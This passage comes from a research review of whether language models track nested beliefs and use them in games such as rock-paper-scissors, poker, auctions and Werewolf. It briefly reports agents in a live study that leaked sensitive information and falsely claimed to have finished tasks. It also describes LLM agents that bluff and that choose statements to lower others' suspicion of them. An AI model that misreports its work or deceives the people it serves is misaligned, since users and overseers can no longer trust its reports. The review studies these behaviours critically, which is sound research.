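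An answer could match a shorter chain by coincidence, so the researchers tested which parts of the story the two smaller models had relied on. They took one paragraph at a time, blocked the connections through which the question and answer could draw on it, and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer fell.

When the answer was correct, blocking the paragraph with the event that settled the full question typically made that answer over 100,000 times less likely. Blocking a paragraph that settled only a shorter chain reduced the answer's probability by less than half. When the answer was wrong and matched a shorter chain, blocking the paragraph for that chain had the largest effect in 81% of Gemma's cases and 90% of Qwen3's, while blocking the paragraph that should have decided the answer had almost no effect.

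This is good evidence that these errors come from using the wrong part of the story rather than careless guessing. It applies only to the two smaller models, since the researchers could not inspect the others in this way. It also doesn't show whether a model that answers correctly represents the intermediate beliefs or finds the right paragraph without representing them.

### Writing down who saw what

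If models pick the wrong event, separating reading the story from searching it should help. HopTrace has a language model read the story once and list its events, noting who had access to each and who knew about that access. An ordinary program then looks up the latest event that determines each layer of belief.

The notes have to record which character knows what the other knows. When Murat secretly watches Ayla move the chocolate, he knows that she knows where it is, but she doesn't know that he does. A note of this event can therefore be used to answer what Murat thinks Ayla thinks, but not what Ayla thinks Murat thinks. Accuracy fell by 23.5 percentage points when the notes only listed who was involved. A second-order model is more than two first-order models combined, since accuracy fell by 39.9 points when the program worked backwards through each character's own beliefs instead of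 searching separately for each layer.

On the certified narratives, HopTrace averaged 70.3% at fourth order, compared with 39.3% when the models reasoned step by step. When the models used extended thinking, it still raised fourth-order accuracy from 60.5% to 83.2%. But at second order it averaged 67.0%, compared with 62.0% for step-by-step reasoning and 67.5% for TimeToM, an earlier method that prompts the model repeatedly. Explicit records mainly help with chains of belief longer than most strategic problems need.

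The remaining errors seem to occur when models read the story. On 90 questions, the program answered 73.1% correctly using notes written by models and 100% using correct notes. If a model misses who noticed whom while reading, it cannot recover that information later by searching more carefully.

### Answering and acting

An agent that can say what another believes may still not use that knowledge when it acts. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others "literal" theory of mind and the ability to adapt to them "functional" theory of mind. They measure the functional kind by how many fewer points an agent earns than it would with the best possible response to its actual partner.

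In one study, researchers had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. Llama-2 70B predicted that move correctly 96.8% of the time. If it had acted on its predictions, it would have scored about 0.05 points a round less than perfect play. It actually scored 0.97 less, nearly as far below perfect play as a player choosing at random. A simple program that used a table of past outcomes scored 0.08 less. A later model, Llama-3 70B, still scored 0.24 less than perfect play when the researchers told it the opponent's next move.

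A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, showed the opposite gap. It lost only 0.07 points a round, although it predicted just 63.7% of the opponent's moves when asked. But it lost 0.91 points a round in the same game when the opponent's moves depended on the model's own.

The models tested are now old. Their opponent had no beliefs worth modelling, so the test needed only a zero-order model. It still shows that answering questions and choosing actions can draw on different abilities. Riemer and colleagues also accept that an agent can adapt perfectly without an explicit model of its partner.

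*EnactToM* provides more recent evidence from tasks that depend on what each agent knows. Small teams of agents have to arrange objects in a simulated house. Each agent has private information, can't enter some rooms and can send only a few messages. At the end, the agents also answer questions such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in. The deepest tasks involve second-order models, as this report counts them. Before accepting a task, the researchers checked that agents could complete it when they all had the same information, so failures shouldn't come from trouble moving around or handling objects.

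The table gives average scores for the four models with complete runs:

| Model | Standard: tasks completed | Standard: belief questions | Hard: tasks completed | Hard: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

On the hard tasks, all seven models tested were far better at answering questions about beliefs than at completing the tasks. They averaged 45.0% on the belief questions, but none completed any task in all three attempts. Gemini-Pro passed the belief questions in all three attempts on 37.5% of the tasks.

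The way the researchers produced the hard tasks exaggerates this gap. The program that wrote them worked mostly from examples that earlier models had failed to complete, which lowers task scores but not necessarily belief scores. Every model had higher belief scores on the hard tasks than on the standard ones, so the belief questions in the hard tasks were probably easier. On the standard tasks, both Gemini models did better at completing the tasks than at answering the belief questions. Completing a task only requires the objects to end up in the right state, so a team can succeed without its members knowing what their partners believe.

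The researchers examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one case, the only agent that knew which table to use tried to message a partner it couldn't reach, then sent an irrelevant fact to one it could. Some agents with private goals announced them immediately, which let their partners block them. That mistake would seriously hurt an agent trying to exploit or collude with others.

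Failures in live systems are harder to interpret. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing language-model agents that had email and chat accounts. Some agents disclosed sensitive information, and some reported finishing tasks they had not finished. The agents also had trouble using their tools and working out whose instructions to follow, so it is unclear how much a better model of other people's knowledge would have helped.

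### From stories to play

A low score on belief stories is weak evidence that a model will play games badly. Many of the exploiters and colluders in the earlier sections don't need to model anyone's beliefs, because the public record gives them enough information. Games also provide feedback, so an agent that misjudges a rival loses points and can change its behaviour, while a model reading a story gets no feedback on its errors. The *EnactToM* scores also support this, since o3 gave the best answers about beliefs on the standard tasks, but Gemini-Flash completed over three times as many of them.

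Models that fail these tests should also fail in practice when success depends on a private event that has never happened before, such as B seeing A outside the appraiser's office for the first time. If A made the models' typical error, she would consider only what B believes about the painting and bid at once. First-order modelling led to the same costly mistake in the auction example.

Even a perfect score on the certified questions would not fully prepare A for this decision, because she can't be sure whether B saw her. The stories in those questions make clear who saw what, and HopTrace's records cannot represent uncertainty. Since one late bid in twenty fails to arrive, A should bid early only if the chance that B saw her is below 5%.

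## How can second-order modelling be detected in play or inside a model?

An action that fits a second-order model usually fits a simpler rule too. If B sees A at the appraiser's and she then waits until the last seconds, she may have worked out what he knows, or she may just habitually wait when he is in the corridor. Similarly, in rock-paper-scissors, de Weerd and colleagues' second-order strategy at the fastest learning speed makes the same moves as a player who copies the opponent's last move.

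### The same record with different knowledge

The cleanest test varies what the opponent has seen and keeps the record of actions fixed. In the auction, an experimenter could show A the same twenty past sales every time and vary only what she sees B do that morning. The table shows how high she should expect B to bid if she opens at 61.

| What A sees B do | Zero-order model | First-order model | Second-order model |
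|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Read the appraisal | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Watch her leave the appraiser's office | 60 | 60 | 100 |

Only a second-order model changes its prediction in the last row. The situation has to be new to A, so that she can't rely on experience. The test needs a control in which B stands in the corridor with his back to her. If A waits in that case too, she is reacting to his presence rather than to what he has seen.

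None of the studies below uses this complete design, but a few come close. In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, people played repeated games against programs, some of which modelled the players' beliefs. Participants who thought they were playing against each other beat the programs that modelled them, while those who thought they were gambling in a casino lost to them. The experiment varied what players believed about the opponent, but not what the opponent had seen.

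Decrypto, a benchmark that Lupu, Willi and Foerster introduced in 2025, tests something closer to the table's second row, where a first-order model is enough. It is a word game in which Alice sends hints to Bob, who shares her secret keywords, while Eve listens in without knowing them. In one test, a language model in Alice's role has to predict Eve's guess, so it must set aside the keywords, which Eve doesn't know. The researchers found that the latest reasoning models did worse on tests of this kind than older models.

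### Comparing candidate players

Most studies instead take an ordinary sequence of moves and ask which kind of player would have been most likely to produce it. This method, Bayesian model selection, starts with a list of candidates, such as a zero-order agent, a first-order agent and a player who repeats whatever has just won. Before each round, a candidate uses the record so far to give every possible move a probability. It allows for some noise, since otherwise a single unexpected move would rule it out. The calculation is then:

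```
likelihood of a candidate = product, over all rounds, of the probability
                            it gave to the move the player actually made

posterior share           = prior × likelihood
                            ÷ sum of (prior × likelihood) over all candidates
```

In rock-paper-scissors, a first-order and a second-order model of a player might each assign 80% probability to the move its rule predicts and 10% to each of the other two. If the player's moves match the second-order rule in eight of ten rounds and the first-order rule in six, the likelihoods are 0.8⁸ × 0.1² and 0.8⁶ × 0.1⁴, a ratio of 64 to 1. With equal prior probabilities, the second-order model then has a posterior probability of 98%.

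A high posterior share only means that a candidate did better than the others on the list. If the list also includes a player who copies the opponent's last move, that player has the same likelihood as the second-order agent at the fastest learning speed, so each gets just under 50%. More rounds would not separate them.

Researchers therefore include simpler models in the comparison. *The Social Bayesian Brain* includes agents that model beliefs, learners that look for repeated sequences, a reinforcement learner, win-stay-lose-shift and a player who mixes moves at random. *Neurocomputational mechanisms involved in adaptation to fluctuating intentions of others* compares six models with theory of mind against five without, and includes sequence learners because participants tended to use the past two choices when making their next one. The method averages each model's likelihood over any adjustable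 settings, so a flexible model doesn't win just because one of its many settings happens to fit.

People may also differ. Random-effects model selection allows each player to follow a different candidate model and estimates how common each model is in the population.

### How people play matching pennies and the Mod game

The result can depend heavily on whether simpler strategies are considered as alternative explanations. Verbrugge, de Weerd and Diepgrond (2018), in *Estimating the Use of Higher-Order Theory of Mind Using Computational Agents*, applied Bayesian model selection to children and adults playing matching pennies. Many appeared to use theory of mind, but the method also often classified participants as simply reacting to the previous round. The researchers suggest that people may not rely mainly on theory of mind when they compete.

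Matching pennies is a hard game in which to tell the two apart, because a player has only two moves and different rules often recommend the same one. The Mod game, a much larger relative of rock-paper-scissors, gives the rules more room. Players choose numbers arranged in a circle, and a player scores by choosing the number just above the opponent's. Let *h* be her last number and *m* his. At the fastest learning speed, the strategies are:

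| Order he plays at | His next number | The same rule in rock-paper-scissors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *h* + 1 | Beat her last move |
| 1 | *m* + 2 | Play what his own last move would have beaten |
| 2 | *h* + 3 | Copy her last move |
| 3 | *m* + 4 | Beat his own last move |

Rock-paper-scissors is the same game on a circle of three, where adding 3 leads back to the same move, so the second-order rule is the same as copying the opponent. On a larger circle the two rules give different moves, and few people would choose a number three above their opponent's out of habit.

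In *Training the use of theory of mind using artificial agents* (2019), Veltman, de Weerd and Verbrugge had people play this game against programs of different orders. People adapted their own order to the program's. When they knew they were facing second- or third-order agents, they used up to fourth-order theory of mind and scored better. Earlier experiments with other games had found only lower orders. The result shows what people can do when they know what kind of opponent they have, but they may do less unprompted. A player who tried various steps around the circle and kept whichever one scored might also appear to adapt to each opponent's order.

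### Language models as the players

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) applied similar methods to language models in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. In their inspection game, an employee chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The participant played all 150 rounds as the employee, against a program that adapted to the employee's expectations.

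The researchers compared three learning strategies and one that does not learn. A reinforcement learner tracks only its own payoffs, a fictitious player tracks how often the employer inspects, and an "influence" player also considers how its own choices change what the employer expects. Influence play counts as first-order here because it attributes to the employer only an expectation about the employee's next move, although Sohail and colleagues call it second-order.

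Influence play was the best fit for people and for GPT-5. It was also the best fit for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash when the researchers asked them to predict the employer's choice first. Without that request, a reinforcement learner fitted GPT-4.1 best, and for Gemini no learning model fitted better than the one without learning. This change is hard to interpret because the procedure used the stated prediction to select the best reply, which makes a player look more like one that acts on predictions. Gemini's predictions were also right less than half the time, so a belief-modelling candidate can be the best fit for a player that predicts poorly.

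The researchers then checked whether each winning candidate, when it played the game itself, behaved like the player it was supposed to explain. The table compares how often each one worked:

| Player | Winning candidate | Observed share of rounds worked | Simulated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Influence play | 34% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | Influence play | 34% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reinforcement learning | 5% | 59% |
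| DeepSeek | Reinforcement learning | 1% | 66% |

The last two models shirked almost every time. The reinforcement learner won the comparison for them but slowly drifted towards working when it played on its own, so it doesn't describe their play. Even GPT-5's winning candidate switched between working and shirking less often than GPT-5 did, in 43% of rounds rather than 53%.

The same study had people, GPT-5 and DeepSeek play rock-paper-scissors against programs at level 0, 1 or 2. For the language models, the researchers replaced the move names with neutral letters. GPT-5 scored higher against the more sophisticated programs, while people and DeepSeek scored lower. An agent that beats a level-2 program by modelling beliefs needs at least a second-order model. Among the candidate models, a theory-of-mind model best explained GPT-5's moves overall.

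This is the strongest behavioural evidence in the study, but none of the candidates for this game was a sequence learner. The programs followed fixed rules, so a player could also have beaten them by learning how their moves depended on recent rounds. The correlation between players' scores and how often they responded at the right level for their opponent was weak and not statistically significant in any group.

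### Games with a different move for each level

A designer can reduce the ambiguity by choosing the right game. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, require a game in which each level of reasoning, up to some limit, leads to a different action. Many standard games don't meet this requirement. If two players divide a pile of items and a level-0 player claims some of them, a level-1 player claims the rest. A level-2 player responds by claiming the original items, so its action can't be distinguished from a level-0 player's.

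Their new game, Ring 11–20, puts five players in a circle. Each picks a number from 1 to 20 and earns that many points, plus 10 if the number is exactly 3 below the left neighbour's or 3 if it is exactly 7 above the right neighbour's. A level-0 player chooses 20. A level-1 player expects everyone else to choose 20 and so chooses 17, a level-2 player chooses 14 and a level-3 player chooses 11. A level-4 player would earn 18 points by continuing the pattern and choosing 8, but it chooses the number 18 instead, which earns 21 points. The full sequence of choices is 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, after which it returns to 20.

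The jumps matter because a model could otherwise find the right answer without reasoning through the levels. In the other three games, the correct number changes by a constant step from one level to the next, except for the last step in one game. A model that works out the first step can extrapolate the rest.

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro. In one condition, they described the opponent's level of reasoning. In the other, the models could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves, which contained some noise. The table shows the lowest and highest of the four models' scores, using the least noisy histories:

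| Game | Correct when told the level | Correct from past moves | Within one level from past moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49–91% | 81–91% | 81–91% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41–87% | 55–66% | 56–71% |
| All-pay auction | 54–93% | 10–18% | 78–90% |
| Nash demand | 49–88% | 1–3% | 1–6% |

The scores in the second column are good evidence that these models can carry out nested reasoning when asked. In Ring 11–20, Qwen and DeepSeek were right about 86% of the time, which constant steps can't explain. But the instructions supplied much of the structure. For the deeper opponents, they stated that each level best-responds to the one below, down to level 0. A model that can follow this chain when it is given may still not use it against a real opponent without being told to.

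Sonnet had the lowest score in every game when told its opponent's level, mostly because it played one level too low against the deeper opponents. In its written reasoning, it computed the individual best replies correctly but took the wrong number of steps. This error started at about the point where the instructions changed, since they described opponents up to level 3 in ordinary language and named the level directly from level 4 on. Zhang and Sarkar warn that wording and depth changed together, so the design cannot separate their effects. Sonnet may have reached a limit, or it may have read "Level 5" as the level it should play.

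The study attributes the poor scores from past moves to a failure to infer the opponent's reasoning. A rough calculation suggests that much of the drop comes from the scoring. In the Nash demand game, two players each demand part of a prize of 20. If the demands add up to more than 20, the player who demanded less still gets 80% of that demand and the other gets nothing. A level-5 opponent should demand 15, so the study counts 14 as the correct reply. But in the noisy history, this opponent demands 15 only about half the time and usually demands a little less otherwise. Against those demands, asking for 14 earns about 5.5 points on average, while asking for 12 earns about 8.4. A model that chose the best reply to the moves it saw would therefore be marked wrong.

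The same calculation for a level-5 opponent in the all-pay auction gives a best bid one above the supposedly correct one, which fits the high scores within one level. The past-moves condition doesn't require nested reasoning in any case, because the player can see the opponent's most common move and respond to it using only a zero-order model.

### Reordering the record

In *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used roughly the reverse of the fixed-record design. They kept everything relevant to the current decision fixed and changed the pattern of past events. They argue that this pattern should not affect an agent's choice if the agent reasons from the rules of the game.

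Fifty copies of a language model each decided whether to join a project at a publicly known price. Joining gave a copy its private value, between 0 and 49, plus a fixed amount for every participant. With a gain of 0.25 per participant and a price of 27.49, 30 copies join in equilibrium. The participant with the lowest private value gets 20 plus 7.5 from the group, a total of 27.5, which just covers the price. To find this equilibrium, a copy has to estimate how many others will join, which depends on how many participants those others expect.

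The equilibrium depends only on the current price, so the researchers showed the same six prices in different orders. The table shows how far participation by GPT-5 agents typically was from the equilibrium, in number of agents, when the gain per participant was 0.25:

| Order of the prices | No history shown | Last three rounds shown |
|---|---|---|
| Steadily rising | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Steadily falling | 9.0 | 2.1 |
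| Jumping by smaller and smaller amounts | 15.9 | 7.3 |
| Jumping by larger and larger amounts | 17.2 | 3.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that history helps when prices follow a trend but largely stops helping when they jump. They infer that the agents extrapolate instead of reasoning about each other. Their best evidence is the third row's sequence with a gain of 0.75 per participant, where history reduced the error only from 18.7 to 14.2. But the largest improvement in the table, in the fourth row, is on a sequence with no trend, which contradicts the general claim.

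In the column without history, the agents saw only the current price and their own value, so the order of the prices could not have influenced them, yet the errors range from 6.2 to 17.2. Something else must have varied between the runs, and it may also have affected the improvements. If the other agents don't play the equilibrium, an agent with a good model of them should pay attention to what they have done, so using history isn't a sign of shallow reasoning.

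Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, changed what agents knew about the future. Four copies of a Qwen 2.5 model each received 20 tokens a round and could put any number of them into a shared pot, which paid each copy 0.4 tokens for every token in it. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens and then give less, by 0.91 tokens a round in Teo's comparison data. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size.

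The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. But when Teo told it that a round was the last one, it contributed its usual amount at every randomness setting but one. Teo concludes that these models retrieve a level of play associated with a type of game and keep to it, without working backwards from the end or updating their beliefs as they play.

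We can learn little about nested beliefs from the fact that contributions don't drop in the last round. Each token returns only 0.4 to the player who gives it, so a selfish player should keep everything in the last round, whatever it expects from the others. A model that still contributes may simply be cooperative, and training to follow instructions made the models contribute more at the start. The Qwen 2.5 models are also old, and Teo cites a benchmark in which more capable models defect in the last round.

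Teo's other game shows that the measured level of reasoning depends on what a level-0 player is assumed to guess. Players guess a number from 0 to 100 and try to come closest to two-thirds of the average. The largest model guessed 44.44 at every randomness setting. This looks like two steps of reasoning from a level-0 guess of 100, because it is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, but it is less than one step from 50, the level-0 guess Teo assumes.

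### Looking inside the model

Even near-perfect choices may not show how a player reached them. *Logic in the Lab* (2013) describes games that called for second-order theory of mind, in which people with training and prompts made the best possible decision more than 90% of the time. The method in game theory textbooks is to reason backwards from the end of the game, but eye-tracking showed that most participants tried to reason forwards as far as they could.

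If a language model's weights are public, researchers can examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from these numbers. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained probes on a model's activations as it processed short stories. The probes could classify a belief as true or false from both a character's point of view and the reader's.

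A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the belief, but not that the model uses it. If a model playing A has read that B was in the corridor, a probe could probably recover that fact even if the model bases its bids on past sales alone. The probe might also have learned to detect the word "corridor" instead of what B knows. The control with B's back turned would help to rule this out.

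In a causal intervention, researchers change a model's activations and check whether its output changes too. Zhu and colleagues shifted activations along the directions their probes had identified, and the model's accuracy on belief questions changed sharply. This is better evidence that the model uses the information, although shifting activations can also disturb other things that affect the answer.

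Prakash and co-authors (2025) traced the process in more detail in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In their stories, two characters each fill a container, and they may not see what the other does. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The researchers found that a Llama model answers questions about Bob's beliefs in several steps:

- As it reads, it gives each character, container and drink an internal label for its place in the story's order, and stores the labels for Bob and the bottle together with the one for beer.
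- When a question mentions Bob and the bottle, it uses their labels to look back and find the label for beer.
- It then uses that label to look back again and retrieve the word "beer".
- If the story says that Bob can see Carla, it creates another label for this fact, which it uses to add what Carla did to Bob's beliefs.

To test these steps, they copied activations from one story into another and checked whether the answer changed as they had predicted. This goes further than a probe because it shows where the model stores a piece of information and which later step depends on it.

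These questions concern first-order beliefs. Whether Bob can see Carla affects what he believes about her cup, but none of the steps represents what Carla thinks Bob has seen. The attention-blocking experiments in *Beyond Belief Nesting* covered nested beliefs, but only in stories. None of these studies examines a model that uses a nested belief to choose a move against an opponent.

An experimenter could fill this gap by combining an intervention with the fixed-record design. A language model would play A twice, with identical past sales. In the first run, B sees her leave the appraiser's, and in the second he is looking the other way. The experimenter would copy the activations that seem to represent what B saw from the first run into the second. If the model then waited instead of bidding at once, this would show that its bid depends on those activations. To show that they represent what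 B knows, the experimenter would also have to find the same effect in new situations, such as when B learns about her visit from a receipt, because activations that encode only being seen in a corridor could produce the same change.

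## Do language models exploit opponents better when they model their beliefs?

Researchers can also test a language model through its behavior, by checking whether it scores higher when a prompt or an added module makes it consider what its opponent believes. Several experiments have found such gains, and some researchers attribute them to second-order theory of mind. In most of these cases, the added model of the opponent is only first-order by de Weerd and colleagues' definition, and it comes with other changes that could raise an agent's score on their own.

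### Three prompts for a poker player

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Suspicion-Agent*, had GPT-4 play Leduc Hold'em, a small version of poker in which each player has one private card and the two share a public one. GPT-4 received the rules and the history of play but no training. The researchers compared three prompts:

- The plain prompt asked GPT-4 to review past hands and make a plan, and treated all of the opponent's possible actions as equally likely.
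- The second prompt asked how the opponent tended to play different cards, which card he probably held and how he would respond to each plan.
- The third prompt also asked what the opponent, who could see only GPT-4's actions, would believe about how it played different cards.

Guo and colleagues call the second prompt first-order and the third second-order. By the definitions used for the rock-paper-scissors agents, these prompts are zero-order and first-order, because a belief about how someone plays isn't a belief about that person's beliefs.

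GPT-4 did better with each successive prompt. Over 100 hands against DMC, a program that had trained by playing itself, GPT-4 lost 72 chips with the plain prompt, lost 26 with the second, and won 24 with the third. Against CFR+, a program that approximates an equilibrium strategy, GPT-4 lost 89 chips with the plain prompt and 22 with the third.

A hundred hands is a short match, since a player can win or lose up to 14 chips per hand. If a player typically wins or loses four chips per hand, luck shifts the total by about 40 in either direction. GPT-3.5 in the same framework won 49 chips against DMC, twice as many as GPT-4 did, but lost 126 to CFR+ and 200 to a third program.

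The opponents also make a belief-based explanation less likely. Both programs had finished learning before the match, so neither was forming beliefs about GPT-4. DMC often checked when its card didn't match the public one, and GPT-4 learned to raise after those checks to make DMC fold. An agent that only counted how often DMC folded after checking could do the same. The third prompt made GPT-4 raise more often than the other two did, so a prompt of similar length that recommended more bluffing would have been a useful control.

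Some of GPT-4's success depended on seeing the opponent's card after every hand, which let it match past actions to cards. When the researchers hid these cards, its loss to CFR+ over 50 hands grew from 16 chips to 45.

### An auction where the rivals also reason

*HARBOR* (Jiang, Xiong and Liu, 2025) came closer to testing a real second-order model. Three copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet bid against each other for ten houses in open auctions. Each copy had a persona, such as a first-time buyer or an environmental activist, that matched two of the houses, but its overall aim was profit. The study gave one bidder extra abilities and averaged the results over five runs.

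The table gives profit as a percentage of what a single bidder would earn by winning every house at its starting price:

| The bidder's extra abilities | Bidder's profit | Rivals' average profit | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.45 | 23.2 | 69.8 |
| Knows the rivals' personas | 26.18 | 24.8 | 75.8 |
| Infers their personas and has a strategy menu | 32.54 | 21.6 | 75.8 |
| Knows their personas and has a strategy menu | 35.81 | 21.7 | 79.2 |
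| Second-order modelling, against rivals that infer personas and have the menu | 22.68 | 24.7 | 72.1 |

Knowing the rivals' personas added less than three points. A persona is a preference, so this condition tests the effect of knowing rivals' goals and gives little evidence about modelling their beliefs. The gain is also small compared with the variation between bidders. In another of the paper's experiments, two rivals with the same abilities earned 32.35% and 23.60%.

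The strategy menu helped much more. Before each decision, the bidder had to choose one of six reasons for raising or quitting. Only one, raising to drain a competitor's budget, mentions how much a rival values the house. The others include saving money for a better house and avoiding a bidding war. Much of the gain may therefore have come from more disciplined bidding, but this wasn't tested separately because every bidder with the menu also had information about personas.

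The second-order bidder also considered what its rivals had worked out about its own preferences. If it thought a rival knew that it wanted farms, for example, it could bid on other properties as a decoy to try to buy the farms cheaply. It earned slightly less than either rival, and less than the bidder with no extra abilities had earned in the first condition.

This doesn't show that second-order modelling is useless, because the rivals changed at the same time. There was no comparison auction in which all three bidders inferred personas and used the menu but none had a second-order prompt. Bidders in that auction would probably earn similar amounts, so if second-order modelling had a large benefit, the bidder using it should have earned more than its rivals. Five runs could easily have missed a small benefit.

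When only one bidder had the menu and accurate personas, it earned 14 points more than its average rival. That lead vanished when the rivals had similar tools. The three bidders' combined profit also fell from 79.2% to 72.1%, because competition pushed prices up. They still kept slightly more between them than when nobody modelled anyone, so the effects of their modelling mostly cancelled out. In de Weerd and colleagues' bargaining game, the responder benefited in a similar way when both rivals anticipated each other's offers.

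### Remembering actions or modelling beliefs

A language model that keeps notes on its opponents might do better because it has worked out what they believe, or because it remembers what they did. The poker experiment in *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026) illustrates how hard it is to separate these two explanations.

Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played up to 100 hands of Texas Hold'em in each of 20 sessions. In ten sessions, all three players could keep a file of notes between hands. In the other ten, the researchers told them not to create or open any files. Five sessions of each kind also included advice on poker strategy.

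Another copy of the model then scored the notes for theory of mind. The last column converts its levels to the orders used for the rock-paper-scissors agents:

| Level | Example of a note | Model of the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about opponents | None |
| 1 | He folds 30% of the time | Zero-order |
| 2 | He is aggressive | Zero-order |
| 3 | When he bets and then checks, he is probably weak | Zero-order |
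| 4 | Raise more often, because he folds under pressure | Zero-order |
| 5 | He knows I play cautiously, so he will believe my bluffs | First-order |

Sessions with notes reached an average maximum of about 3, although the paper also says that individual players often reached 5. Every session without notes scored 0. Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for behaviour that resembles theory of mind.

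The scoring can't support that conclusion because it covered only the notes. Players who weren't allowed to write notes were bound to score 0, whatever they inferred about their opponents during play. GPT-4o largely agreed with the scores when it checked a sample, but this only shows that two models interpreted the same notes similarly.

The results on deception probably have the same flaw. The researchers separated ordinary bluffs from targeted bluffs, which a player made because it expected a particular opponent to fold. Ordinary bluffs occurred in all four conditions. Targeted bluffs occurred in 18.2% of hands with notes and advice, 11.6% of hands with notes alone, and none of the hands without notes. But a player without notes had little chance to leave evidence that it expected a fold.

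The players' opening moves provide a measure that doesn't depend on what they wrote. Those with notes and advice followed a standard chart 67% of the time, compared with 79% for those with advice alone. Lin and Hou interpret the difference as a deliberate departure from optimal play to exploit particular opponents. But the chart is very cautious. Following it means playing at most the best 25% of hands, while Lin and Hou say the best strategy with three players is to enter 45–55% of them. A player could therefore improve against any opponent by departing from the chart.

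The study can't show whether notes helped anyone win, because all three players in a session had the same abilities and one player's gain was another's loss. The final gap between the richest and poorest players was larger in sessions with notes and advice, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Other measurements suggest that the notes had some connection to play. After a player first described an opponent, its behaviour changed about twice as much as the behaviour of players without notes did at arbitrary points, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The descriptions were right in 31 of 56 cases (55.4%), which is no better than guessing. The players were copies of one model, so there may have been few differences to find.

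Memory of opponents' actions alone could explain these differences. In one example, a player noted that an opponent named Doyle tended to fold to aggression late in a hand. The player then raised three times with a weak hand until Doyle folded. The player had noted a habit without attributing any belief to Doyle.

A better experiment would give every player the same log of past actions and vary only what each has to write about it:

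- how often each opponent has folded, called and raised;
- what each opponent will probably do next;
- what each opponent believes about the player's cards and habits;
- what each opponent thinks the player believes about the opponent's own cards.

The notes would have to be equally long, and players with different instructions would have to compete at the same table. If the fourth group won chips from the third, second-order modeling would be the likely reason. Lin and Hou suggest another useful control, in which players write down their reflections but can't keep them.

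An earlier system, *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), did well with careful predictions of behaviour. It used a language model to guess other agents' strategies in plain words, such as "always defects", and to predict from each guess what they would do next. After each prediction, the guess's score moves 30% of the way towards 1 if the prediction was correct, or towards −1 if it was wrong. The agent relies on a guess once its score reaches 0.7. Starting from zero, this takes four correct predictions in a row, and one mistake then cuts the score to about 0.23.

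The agent outperformed other language-model agents in most of 30 competitive, cooperative and mixed scenarios. It also beat agents trained by reinforcement learning in three of four environments. Cross and colleagues found that testing and refining its guesses was important in complex scenarios. They call the part that does this a theory-of-mind module, but a guess such as "always defects" is a zero-order model.

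### Tracking suspicions and expectations

Beliefs matter more directly in a game where players vote on whom they distrust. In *MultiMind*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) built an agent for One Night Ultimate Werewolf, in which five players spend three rounds discussing who the werewolf is and then vote. A small neural network estimates how strongly each player suspects every other player. Before speaking, the agent runs 500 rounds of search through possible statements and chooses the one that should leave the others least suspicious of it.

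A model of who suspects whom is first-order, because the suspicions are about players' roles and not anyone's beliefs, although Zhang and colleagues describe this as second-order reasoning. The agent does plan to change those suspicions, as the deceptive sender did in the ultimatum game.

In 400 games with a random mix of players, the agent won 49.8% of the time, compared with 37.8–42.3% for four other designs. In separate games against the weakest of these designs, it won 66% with 500 rounds of search but only 51% with 200. Replacing the network with a much slower language model raised the 200-round win rate only to 53%.

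These comparisons vary how the agent estimates beliefs and how long it searches, but none tests the agent without belief estimates. A network that predicted votes directly from what players said might do just as well, since people usually vote against those they suspect. Part of the agent's lead came from weak opponents. In games that each included one of eight human volunteers, it won 42.2%, while the best of the other designs won 40.6%.

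A newer approach trains a model to describe its opponent's reasoning correctly. In He, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Strat-Reasoner*, language models play two-player games in which they take turns. Before each move, a model writes down:

- what the opponent intended by the last move;
- what the opponent expects the model to do now;
- what the model itself intends;
- what the opponent will do next.

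During training, another copy of the model compares the first two answers with what the opponent wrote about its own intentions and expectations, and compares the last answer with the opponent's next move. The average of these comparisons becomes part of the training signal, so a model can learn from a mistake about the opponent's beliefs even when it wins the game.

He and colleagues call the second answer a second-order belief, but it matches the first-order example "she thinks I will play rock". Their method improved performance by an average of 22.1% across several games. That figure combines the effects of the template, the comparisons and the additional training, so it doesn't isolate the gain from considering the opponent's expectations.

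### Creating beliefs by arranging what others see

An agent can also influence beliefs without saying anything, by controlling what others see. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this deliberately. A model receives a list of beliefs that characters should hold and has to produce those beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms.

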